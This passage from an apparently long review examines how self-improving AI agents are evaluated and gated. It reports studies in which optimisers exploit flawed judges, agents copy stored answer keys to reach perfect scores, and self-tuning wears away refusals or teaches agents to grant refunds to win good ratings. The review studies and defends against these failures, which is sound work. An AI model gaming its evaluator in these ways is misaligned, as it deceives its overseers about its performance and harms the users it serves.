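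In ZayxShawn's experiments, PACE adopted less than one edit per run when there was no real improvement to find. When the researcher planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, PACE adopted only the edit that removed it. A paired test with a fixed sample size did equally well in this case. With a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by 18 points, PACE gained 14 points, while the loop that kept every higher-scoring edit gained all 18.

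PACE's 5% limit applies to each draft separately, so 50 useless drafts can still produce 2.5 adoptions on average. The experiments also reused the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn does not prove that the limit still holds under this reuse.

### When the traffic changes

All of these guarantees assume that the tested tickets resemble the ones the agent will handle next. Suppose the shop tests draft B (believe the customer's delivery date) on live tickets in December, when many orders arrive in several parcels. The draft may win because it really is better for December's tickets. In January, the split deliveries stop and customers start disputing dates on gifts they don't want, so the same draft loses money.

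Wu and colleagues point out that dividing time into periods, each with its own error budget, doesn't solve this, because each period still needs evidence that applies to it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the effect of changing traffic. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 5% of the traffic is replaced, a fixed agent's average score can move by up to 0.05. The paper subtracts the accumulated shift in traffic from the improvement it can guarantee, so a proven gain of 0.04 could disappear.

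Running the old and new versions on the same day's tickets at least keeps the shop from mistaking a change in customers for a change in the agent. It doesn't help if the agent itself changes the traffic, as draft B might once customers learn that it accepts what they say.

### Acceptance rules that systems use

Many systems use simpler rules that set no formal limit on error. Four designs show how these rules vary: *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) and the memory gate in *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A harness is everything around the model that a developer can edit, including prompts, tools and control code.

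| | Tasks the gate uses | Improvement required | Losses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Two fixed sets, two attempts per task | A higher total on at least one set | No lower total on either set |
| GRASP | 36 earlier tasks, half failed and half passed | More fixes than regressions, net of a re-run | No more failures among the passed tasks than in the re-run |
| HarnessEvolve | The current batch of 40 and up to two recent batches | None, since a tie on the current batch passes | One task in 40 on each recent batch |
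| Memory gate | 8 similar tasks, 16 counterexamples, 16 solved tasks | Average gain of 3 points on similar tasks | 5% failures on counterexamples, 1 point on solved tasks |

Self-Harness shows its proposer the runs from one set of tasks and hides the runs from the other. Its rule stops an edit from gaining on the visible tasks at the expense of the hidden ones, but it makes no allowance for chance. If a useless edit changes ten results at random on each set, it passes 33% of the time. The published algorithm also merges all the edits that pass in a round without first testing the merged version against the old one.

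Across three models and three benchmarks, every final version scored higher on both sets. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the gate had already rejected edits that lowered the score on the hidden tasks. With GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on hidden tasks is one more success in 66 attempts. Other gains are far too large to be luck, such as the same model's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on AppWorld.

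GRASP deals with a subtler error. An erratic agent will pass some of the tasks it failed before, and fail some it passed, without any change to its instructions. GRASP therefore re-runs the current version on the same 36 tasks and measures each draft against that. If $F$ counts the previously failed tasks that now pass, $R$ counts the previously passed tasks that now fail, and $F_0$ and $R_0$ are the same counts for the current version, a draft must satisfy

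$$(F - F_0) - (R - R_0) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R \le R_0.$$

Moll and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench, where an agent works with a server of patient records. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 88.8%, or to 81.8% without the condition on $R$. When the system adopted its one proposed edit per round without any gate, accuracy was 40.1%, no better than without learning. Two further versions ran all the gate's tests but ignored the results when choosing an edit. They reached 67% and 71%, so the benefit came from acting on the scores.

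Moll and colleagues also added the gate to five other learning methods. With one proposal per update, all five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but none improved on unfamiliar types. A gate can only select from the edits a method proposes, and they attribute GRASP's better results on unfamiliar types to its small library of instructions, where it can revise and delete entries as well as add them.

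Eighteen previously passed tasks are also a small sample for detecting what an edit breaks. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, there is a 40% chance that the 18 include none of the broken ones. GRASP already uses about 411 test runs for each batch of 48 training tasks, so a larger sample would require a lot of compute.

HarnessEvolve, built at Huawei, uses a separate agent as the gate. The agent reads each edit before any scoring and rejects those that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness or add more than five worked examples. This catches a kind of memorisation that raises scores on the training tasks. Without the check, accuracy on questions about the company's network products fell from 86.9% to 80.1% with Qwen3.6-27B.

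The scoring rule that follows is lenient. A tie on the current batch is enough to pass, and even a good score there is weak evidence because the batch contains the failures that prompted the edit. Each edit may also lose one task in 40 on recent batches, compared with the latest version rather than the original, so ten edits that each lost 2.5 points would together lose 25. Wu and colleagues trace this problem to a 2021 study of medical prediction software by Feng, Emerson and Simon, who called it "bio-creep". As a partial safeguard, HarnessEvolve picks the saved version with the best score on a separate validation set after each pass through the training tasks. Jiang and colleagues report results on a further test set, which makes their final scores more trustworthy than a score the gate has already used.

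### Lessons that help nearby and harm elsewhere

An average can hide a lesson that works in one situation and fails in a similar one. To study this, Tang and colleagues had an agent write a lesson after each task. They then compared its performance with and without the lesson on four groups of tasks: the original task and its close neighbours, new tasks where the lesson should help, similar-looking tasks where it shouldn't apply, and tasks the agent could already solve.

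Many lessons that helped on the new tasks hurt performance on the look-alike tasks. Broad, vaguely worded lessons did the most harm. Selecting lessons that improved the original task didn't prevent this harm, and errors built up as the agent stored more lessons. Many harmful lessons contained a sound rule that applied too widely, and narrowing the rule's scope kept much of the benefit.

Draft B is a lesson of this kind, right for the customer with two parcels and wrong for the customer with the jacket.

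The researchers' memory gate requires the agent to state when a lesson applies, what it changes and how to check the result. The gate then applies the lesson temporarily and checks for both gains and counterexamples. If a lesson helps only in a recognisable set of cases, the agent may narrow it once and try again. In one set of 380 candidate lessons, the gate accepted 104. It rejected another 101 that had gained enough on similar tasks to pass a gate measuring only gains, but failed on an average of 23% of counterexamples. Removing the counterexamples raised the harmful share of stored lessons from 3.6% to 10.6%.

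Sixteen counterexamples are few for a 5% limit. A single failure is a rate of 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all 16. A lesson that fails 10% of the time would still pass all 16 in 19% of cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 counterexamples without a failure.

Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee, but for a stricter gate that uses confidence limits instead of raw averages and draws fresh test cases for the final decision. With only 16 counterexamples, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 17% even when there are no failures, so this gate would reject every lesson.

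### What a guarantee for every update would require

Cai and colleagues work out what a gate must establish for an agent to keep improving. They assume that every result has a score between 0 and 1, and that the mix of tasks doesn't depend on the agent. Let $Z$ be the share of tasks the current agent fails, $L$ the improvement on those tasks averaged over all tasks, and $D$ the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it handles correctly. The new version's overall gain is then at least

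$$L - (1-Z)D.$$

For draft A, the gate tickets give $L = 0.08$, $Z = 0.26$ and $D = 2/74 \approx 0.027$, so the gain is 6 points. But these are estimates from 100 tickets, and the gate has to allow for errors in all three. It sets a minimum $\tau$ for the estimate of $L$ and a maximum $\delta$ for the estimate of $D$, and requires

$$\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0,$$

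where each $\varepsilon$ is the possible error in one estimate. Suppose the shop sets $\tau$ and $\delta$ at draft A's own figures. If each error could be 5 points, the left side is about −3 points and the draft fails. If each is at most 1 point, the draft passes with a guaranteed gain of about 4 points, but that precision takes thousands of tickets.

The main result is that if the error probabilities for all the updates sum to at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains, even though each update depends on the ones before it. But the developers must refresh the reference data after every adoption, because the new agent fails on different tasks.

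The rule also stops working as the agent gets better, because it counts the whole permitted change on working tasks as a possible loss. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, with $\delta$ at 5%, that possible loss is 4.75 points and only 5 points of improvement remain, so a measurement error of a quarter of a point is enough to block every further update. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that counts only the losses measured for the particular draft, so it can approve changes beyond the point where the first rule blocks them all. Under any rule, though, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one.

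They also ran an experiment showing how many good changes a cautious gate can reject. Agents working on data science programming problems produced 288 candidate changes, and only two passed validation. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the candidates met the target, depending on how the agents had generated them, though with wide margins of error. One rejected candidate improved the overall score on those tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. The gate's estimate of its contribution on failed tasks was 14.6 points, but with only 48 validation tasks the lower limit on that estimate was 3.8, below the required 5.

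## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

A gate compares scores, so it protects an agent only if a higher score means better work. Random grading errors add noise to the comparison, which a larger graded dataset reduces. If the grading error is consistent, adding tasks only makes the wrong result look more certain, and a loop that keeps high-scoring prompts will tend to drift towards ones that benefit from the error.

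### Random and consistent errors

Suppose the refund shop replaces its labelled answers with a judge that gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong. A prompt with true accuracy $a$ will then score, on average,

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.$$

The current prompt has a true success rate of 74% but scores 69.2%, while draft A has a true rate of 80% but scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, so the shop needs nearly twice as many tickets to detect the difference, but draft A still tends to score higher.

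Now suppose the judge grades by how pleased the customer is. In 10 of every 100 tickets, the customer gives a false delivery date, and the agent refuses the refund under the current prompt but pays it under draft B. Draft B also fixes the agent's errors on four other tickets, so its true accuracy is $74 - 10 + 4 = 68\%$. The judge marks the ten correct refusals as failures and the ten mistaken payments as successes, so it scores the current prompt at 64% and draft B at 78%.

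Some consistent errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score, which overstates quality but still ranks the versions correctly. Errors are dangerous when a change to the prompt can trigger them more often.

Reward hacking means raising the score through such an error while doing the real task no better, or worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a sound proof and an invented one might both pass, and optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce.

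### Four failures in working systems

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of evaluator errors in prompt-tuning loops. Wahi, an engineer who ran such loops in production for several months, describes eleven kinds of evaluation failure across ten test suites. Nine suites covered contract and compliance review, and the tenth covered code quality. All the models came from one proprietary family released in 2026, which Wahi does not name.

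In an early prototype, a model was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5, to reduce the average distance between the judge's ratings and a set of reference ratings. One draft replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the error-handling code in the software that reads the ratings silently filled in a 3 each time. Nobody had thought of that code as part of the evaluator. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate chose the draft with no rubric.

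The second failure began with a wrong label. A program that turned reviewers' notes into labels looked for a particular piece of text and recorded "compliant" if that text was missing, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement labelled "compliant" lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the evaluator counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

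In the third case the labels were sound, but the judge gave higher grades to explanations that used certain terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation the agent wrote opened with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

Some agents in early tests could access stored copies of the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, runs that used these copies scored 100%, while the same agent scored 68.1% once Wahi removed access. Across six suites, every run that used the stored answers scored 100%, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

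Evaluation errors can also block good changes. One edit led the agent to return its findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed because it expected a different format. Depending on how the system handled the crash, either the correct work scored zero or the run stopped.

Wahi came across these failures while building products, not through a systematic search, so these cases show that such failures happen in real systems but not how often.

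### Trying to fix the judge

Wahi tried to correct the code-quality judge by improving its rubric over several rounds, adding tighter definitions, limits on the score for known defects and instructions to check the work step by step. In those rounds, the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above its initial 46.3%.

The judge sometimes noticed a flaw and approved of it. In one library, the code caught every error and silently discarded it, which hides faults from the library's maintainers. The judge noticed this and praised it as defensive programming, so telling it to look more carefully wouldn't help with mistakes like this.

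Agreement did rise, to 51.9%, when Wahi kept the rubric and made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice. The evidence for this is thin, because the suite has only 54 code repositories and the gain over the original judge is three repositories. Human experts rated only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated to their ratings rated the rest.

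### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's main remedy is a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit and a third reviews it. None of them has tools or can see the held-out cases. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved edits.

The coordinator applies an edit $p$ to the prompt $S$ only if

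$$M(p) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

$M(p)$ is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, $T(p)$ is 1 if the reviewing model approves it, and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one worked example, normally allow at most two changed instructions, and look for text telling the agent to open files or run commands. They also confirm that the required output format is unchanged. The reviewer can't overrule a mechanical rejection.

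PROCTOR also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a case with a faulty answer key, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so when agents passed the case, Wahi knew they had seen the key. A perfect score on a suite with such a case now triggers an investigation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also by Wahi, adds that a pass could come from a coincidence or an unrelated bug, and that these cases should stay out of the main quality score.

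Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

In all six cases where the pass rate fell, the edit had passed the mechanical checks and the reviewing model had approved it. Only running the agent again revealed the damage. One of these edits cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

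The total of 13 somewhat overstates what the automatic checks achieved. It includes the gutted prompt, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The two edits with too many examples occurred because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples, while the check allowed one.

PROCTOR would also struggle to catch an edit that copies the judge's vocabulary. Such an edit could follow every mechanical rule, and the final test uses the same judge that rewards the vocabulary, so only the reviewing model or a person could stop it. The reviewer is a language model with similar weaknesses, and the drafting model gets up to three attempts and can see the reviewer's objections. An edit accepted on the third attempt may therefore satisfy the reviewer without being any better.

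Wahi also acknowledges that most suites have fewer than 20 cases, that each result comes from a single run, and that nobody else can reproduce the work because the systems are private. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the study's only defensible evidence that an improvement generalised, but the held-out gain amounts to just two of 19 cases.

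### Is the exploit visible in the prompt?

A prompt is readable, so a person might spot an exploit that the tests reward. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this in November 2026 with three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable:

| Task | Intended behaviour | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions correctly | On half the questions, choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint |
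| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond sensibly to a user's delusional idea | Agreeing with users whose history shows that they trust AI blindly |
| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases, then criticise the result | Leaving out the criticism, which might lead the judge to reject the links |

They optimised Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, in two ways. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, changed the model's instructions, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 to propose the changes. Reinforcement learning changed its weights. For the responses that exploited the flaw, they then had GPT-5 check whether the exploit was stated in the optimised prompt (for GEPA) or in the reasoning the model wrote before answering (for reinforcement learning).

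Prompts stated the exploit more often than reasoning did, but how much more often depended on how the researchers ran GEPA. On Word Chain, among versions that frequently exploited the flaw, the trained model's reasoning stated the exploit in 1% of cases. GEPA's prompts stated it in 93% of cases when the researchers had told the proposer to look for exploits and write them down, and in 32% when they had not, though the 32% comes from a single run. The lower figure is more relevant to a company tuning its own agent, because it would not normally include that instruction.

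On Hinted MMLU, the request made almost no difference, and about 95% of all GEPA prompts described the exploit. On Targeted Sycophancy, the trained model's reasoning mentioned the exploit in about 45% of cases at the highest rates of exploitation. The researchers rechecked a sample with Claude Opus 5 and estimated that this figure would rise to about 75%. Judges often disagree about whether a model's reasoning counts as an admission, whereas a GEPA prompt usually contains a direct instruction.

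GEPA without the request also exploited the flaws less. Only one such run on each of Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain produced prompts that exploited the flaw more than 60% of the time. The researchers thought the proposers seemed to avoid suggesting exploits, probably because of their safety training.

### Removing the bad instructions

A prompt also lets an engineer delete an exploit without retraining anything. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the offending instructions and leave the rest. They then measured true reward, their estimate of how well the model did the intended task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Word Chain the results were:

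| Prompt | True reward | Responses that exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| After removing the specific exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| After removing anything that fits a general definition of exploitation | 0.41 | 43% |

Removing the specific exploit halved exploitation but did not end it. The general definition barely helped because Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". Gemini hadn't seen the users' messages asking for critique, so the instruction looked like an ordinary formatting rule. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. A human reviewer would face the same difficulty and needs to know both what the task requires and what the prompt contains.

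Long prompts are harder to review because many of their instructions do nothing. Biddulph and Carroll had a model propose parts to delete and tested each shorter version. They could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the exploits usually remained visible. A team could shorten a prompt this way before asking a person to read it.

The experiments have limits that matter for deployed agents. The researchers optimised only one model. They also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, and they expected prompts to reveal such exploits more clearly than reasoning does. A complicated exploit in a coding task might show up just as clearly in the model's reasoning as in the prompt.

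Some prompts also caused exploitation without describing it. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another instructed the model to use words such as "quantum", and the model began defending delusions with pseudoscience. In an early version of Word Chain, a prompt required the model to avoid weak links and always produce a chain of three words. When it couldn't do both, the model used a weak link and didn't mention the weakness. Biddulph and Carroll saw few such prompts, mostly after they had removed the main exploit, and think that a careful reader would probably notice the odd instructions. A prompt also doesn't need to mention bad behaviour that the model shows without being told.

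### When an agent learns from its own grades

An agent that adapts while deployed and grades its own work can store a wrong answer as a success and reuse it on similar tasks. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents approve their own mistakes. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

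These errors can build up because a wrong memory makes the next answer more likely to be wrong. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p,$$

where $e_0$ is its error rate when all the trusted memories are correct and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong ones mislead it. If the agent passes a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and a share $s$ of its right ones, the wrong share among newly trusted memories is

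$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1-e(p))\,s}.$$

The memory settles where $q(p) = p$.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated these quantities for an agent writing database queries to answer the 1,534 questions in the development set of the BIRD benchmark. They found $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. If wrong memories had no effect on later answers, 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. With that effect included, the equations predict 45%, and the observed share was 42%. This is good evidence of compounding, though not an independent test, because the estimates came from the same runs. Hard questions could also inflate $\kappa$, since they tend to bring up worse memories and are more likely to be answered wrongly anyway, but the researchers found that the effect persisted among questions of similar difficulty.

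Regrading the memories with another model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Let $b$ be the error in a stored grade, and write the second judge's error as $\beta b + \eta$, where $\eta$ is unrelated to $b$. If the agent moves the stored grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the second judge's, the remaining error is

$$\big(1 - \alpha(1-\beta)\big)\,b + \alpha\eta.$$

A judge that repeats the original error has $\beta = 1$. The correction then removes none of $b$, whatever the value of $\alpha$, and only adds noise.

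In the experiments, the correlation between stored grades and correctness was 0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5's factual memories. Regrading with GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, while averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes raised it only to 0.27. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. When all three models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time on these memories, so a unanimous panel can be very misleading.

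On BIRD, the researchers lowered a memory's grade if its query failed to run, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. These checks don't require the correct answer, and about 90% of the memories they flagged were wrong. With the checks, accuracy averaged 56.9% over two runs, compared with 54.0% for the agent that relied on its own grades and 52.4% for one with no memory. Self-graded memory was slightly better than none, but it lost much of the possible benefit.

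The refund agent could use courier records in the same way. If it paid a refund because the customer said a parcel arrived last week, but the courier recorded delivery in March, the shop could downgrade the agent's memory of that refund without waiting for an audit.

### What carries over from other kinds of optimisation

Training a model's weights can also exploit a flawed evaluator, and so can selection, where a system generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares both with prompt optimisation and finds no consistent safety ranking among the three.

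The paper uses a small mathematical model with five possible outputs, whose average quality is 0.31 before optimisation. In one version, the evaluator overrates outputs that are rare at first. As selection draws more samples, quality rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. A method that can make only limited changes, which stands in for prompting, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the overrated outputs. In the other version, the evaluator overrates an output that is already common, so limiting change offers little protection. The limited method raises the evaluator's score from 0.75 to 0.87 while quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04.

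Training has one safeguard that prompt-tuning lacks. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and this limits how much worse the evaluator's overstatement can get:

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

Here $g$ is the amount by which the average score exceeds true quality, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the old and new versions, and $M$ is the width of the range of possible evaluator errors. The KL divergence $d$ measures how differently the two versions respond. If the evaluator's only mistake is to pass some failed tasks, $M$ is 1, and with $d = 0.02$, $g$ can grow by at most 10 points.

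Limiting the number of edits to a prompt gives no such guarantee, because a single sentence can change an agent's behaviour on every task. Edit limits are still useful because they slow the copying of test cases into the prompt and leave reviewers less to check.

Held-out sets, second evaluators and impossible test cases work with all three methods, but they catch different problems. Held-out tasks graded by the same judge will expose a prompt that is overfitted to old cases, but not one that raises scores by using wording the judge scores too highly. A second evaluator may expose the wording problem, unless it also scores that wording too highly.

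### What a reader can catch

Reading a prompt can catch errors that testing misses, and vice versa. Someone comparing the old and new prompts before release could have noticed that the tax rules were gone or that a placeholder had replaced the rubric, although both edits improved the score. The edit that cut a pass rate to 33.3% satisfied a reviewer but failed as soon as the agent ran.

This safeguard depends on someone reading the text before the agent uses it. If the refund agent handles 200 tickets a day and stores a lesson after one in five, it adds 40 lessons a day. Without an approval step, each one can affect the next customer before anyone has seen it. If the agent also retrieves different memories for each ticket, there is no single prompt to review. Two lessons that are harmless separately might conflict together, like the rules about weak links and three-word chains.

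Stored examples are even harder to review, because they can teach an exploit without stating it. Biddulph and Carroll note that a prompt can induce an exploit simply by including examples of it. The refund agent's memory could have the same effect as draft B if it held a dozen past tickets on which the agent accepted the customer's date, paid and graded itself correct. A supervisor searching that memory for a bad rule would find only apparent successes.

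## Can self-tuning wear away an agent's safety behaviour?

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests after learning only from ordinary work, even if nobody has tampered with its tasks or feedback. Experiments have shown this with both offline and online learning. In most of them, the tuning loop optimised task performance and included no check that the agent still refused harmful requests.

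### Refusals lost while learning to code

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. One of their experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that extracts strategies from past work and reuses them on new problems. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds learning from 50 ordinary software repair problems.

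The researchers then put the learned material in the agent's prompt and gave it 160 requests to write malicious software. Before learning, the agent had refused 99.4% of these requests. Afterwards it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

The model's weights stayed the same, so the change must have come from the prompt. But besides the lessons, the new prompt also encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues didn't test that instruction with neutral text in place of the lessons, so the instruction itself may explain part of the drop.

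When the researchers added a reminder that the memories were only for reference and that the agent must decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The refusal rate thus regained 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost.

This experiment used an offline loop, although it is sometimes relevant to online adaptation. SE-Agent learned from stored problems, and its memory didn't change during the safety test. The result therefore shows the danger of learning without a safety test, whether offline or online.

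### A search that selected against refusals

Shao and colleagues found a similar loss with AFlow, which searches for a better sequence of model calls. AFlow started with a single answer-generating step and tested changes to it on programming problems for 20 rounds. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring version. With Qwen2.5-72B as the model, the refusal rate for the same malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

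The winning workflow generated three answers and chose one, which is a sensible way to solve a programming problem. But its selection step tended to favour detailed answers, and in one case it picked fully working malicious code over a simulation that only printed messages.

A simple calculation shows how such a step can remove refusals. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the workflow always preferred code to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did:

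$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%.$$

Real attempts at the same request probably agree more often than this, so the closeness to 5.6% may be a coincidence. Adding a safety instruction to the choosing step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

### Repeating whatever earned good feedback

An agent's record of past feedback can also lead it to act against the people it serves. Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. Some agents offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. When a user had been shot, a medical agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

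Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading record in more than 60% of cases. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memory. Reminding the models to treat memories as references reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, and the service prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. The cases therefore show how models respond to a misleading record, but they don't measure how often ordinary work produces one.

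A separate simulation shows how such a record might develop. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the service agent for 100 rounds, and the agent answered ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly increased. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

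This was one simulation with few test queries. The grading prompt printed for it doesn't match the refund scenario, because it rewards a sales agent for lying about a drone, so it is unclear how the simulated customers scored refunds. Still, a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Unlike a test of a frozen agent, which remains valid for that version, a test of a learning agent can be out of date a few customers later.

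Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the 40-case experiment on 11 newer models. They also published the results without memory. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the models, with and without a reminder intended to make the agent safer:

| | Sales, no memory | Sales, memory | Sales, memory and reminder | Service, no memory | Service, memory | Service, memory and reminder |
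|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Grok-4 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With memory, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of service cases. The reminder solved the problem for some models in sales but made Kimi K2 worse. In service, it reduced the average unsafe rate for those 10 models only from 98% to 88%. Even without the memory, the same 10 models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of sales cases, so the memory did not cause every failure.

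Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields, so the choice of model can matter more than a reminder. However, forty cases are too few to show that the model is immune.

### Does it matter when the agent learns?

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison of offline and online learning. The offline agent used Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures, and its memory was frozen during testing. The online agent used ReasoningBank, which stores shorter lessons, and kept updating its memory during testing. Both agents learned from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests.

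The researchers also ran the control that the SE-Agent experiment lacked. They removed the lessons and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount. Averaged over the five models tested in every condition, the agents carried out these shares of harmful requests:

| | Before learning | After offline learning | After online learning | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
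| Web browsing (BrowserART) | 41.2% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household robot tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 23.3% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Offline and online learning weakened refusals by almost the same amount. The two agents used different memory systems, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate timing, but it gives no sign that learning before release protects refusals by itself. The control also shows that the lessons, rather than the longer prompt, caused most of the damage. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ignored the misleading records in the 40 cases, carried out 23% of the harmful browsing requests after offline learning and 22% after online learning, up from 17% before.

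To find out why, Zhao and colleagues read cases where an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. The lessons mostly described how to complete tasks rather than when to decline them. A procedure for lighting a stove, for example, helps with cooking but also makes it easier for the agent to follow an instruction to start a fire. Giving the agent more lessons at once made it less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

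Some of the apparent loss of safety came from the agent becoming more capable. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. Before learning, the agent had avoided harm partly because it couldn't complete the task.

Storing refusals in an agent's memory can help, but it can also make the agent less useful. In a further online experiment, agents learned from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. When the memory included refusals, GPT-4o's compliance with harmful requests rose much less, but the model also completed fewer legitimate tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

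An agent may also lose the refusals stored in its memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that systems which keep memories according to task performance gradually discard the ones that matter for safety. A rule against giving out a customer's address, for instance, would rarely improve the refund agent's score, because few tickets raise the issue. If the system deletes the rule to save space, later versions of the agent will have no record of it.

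### Harmless preferences in the wrong place

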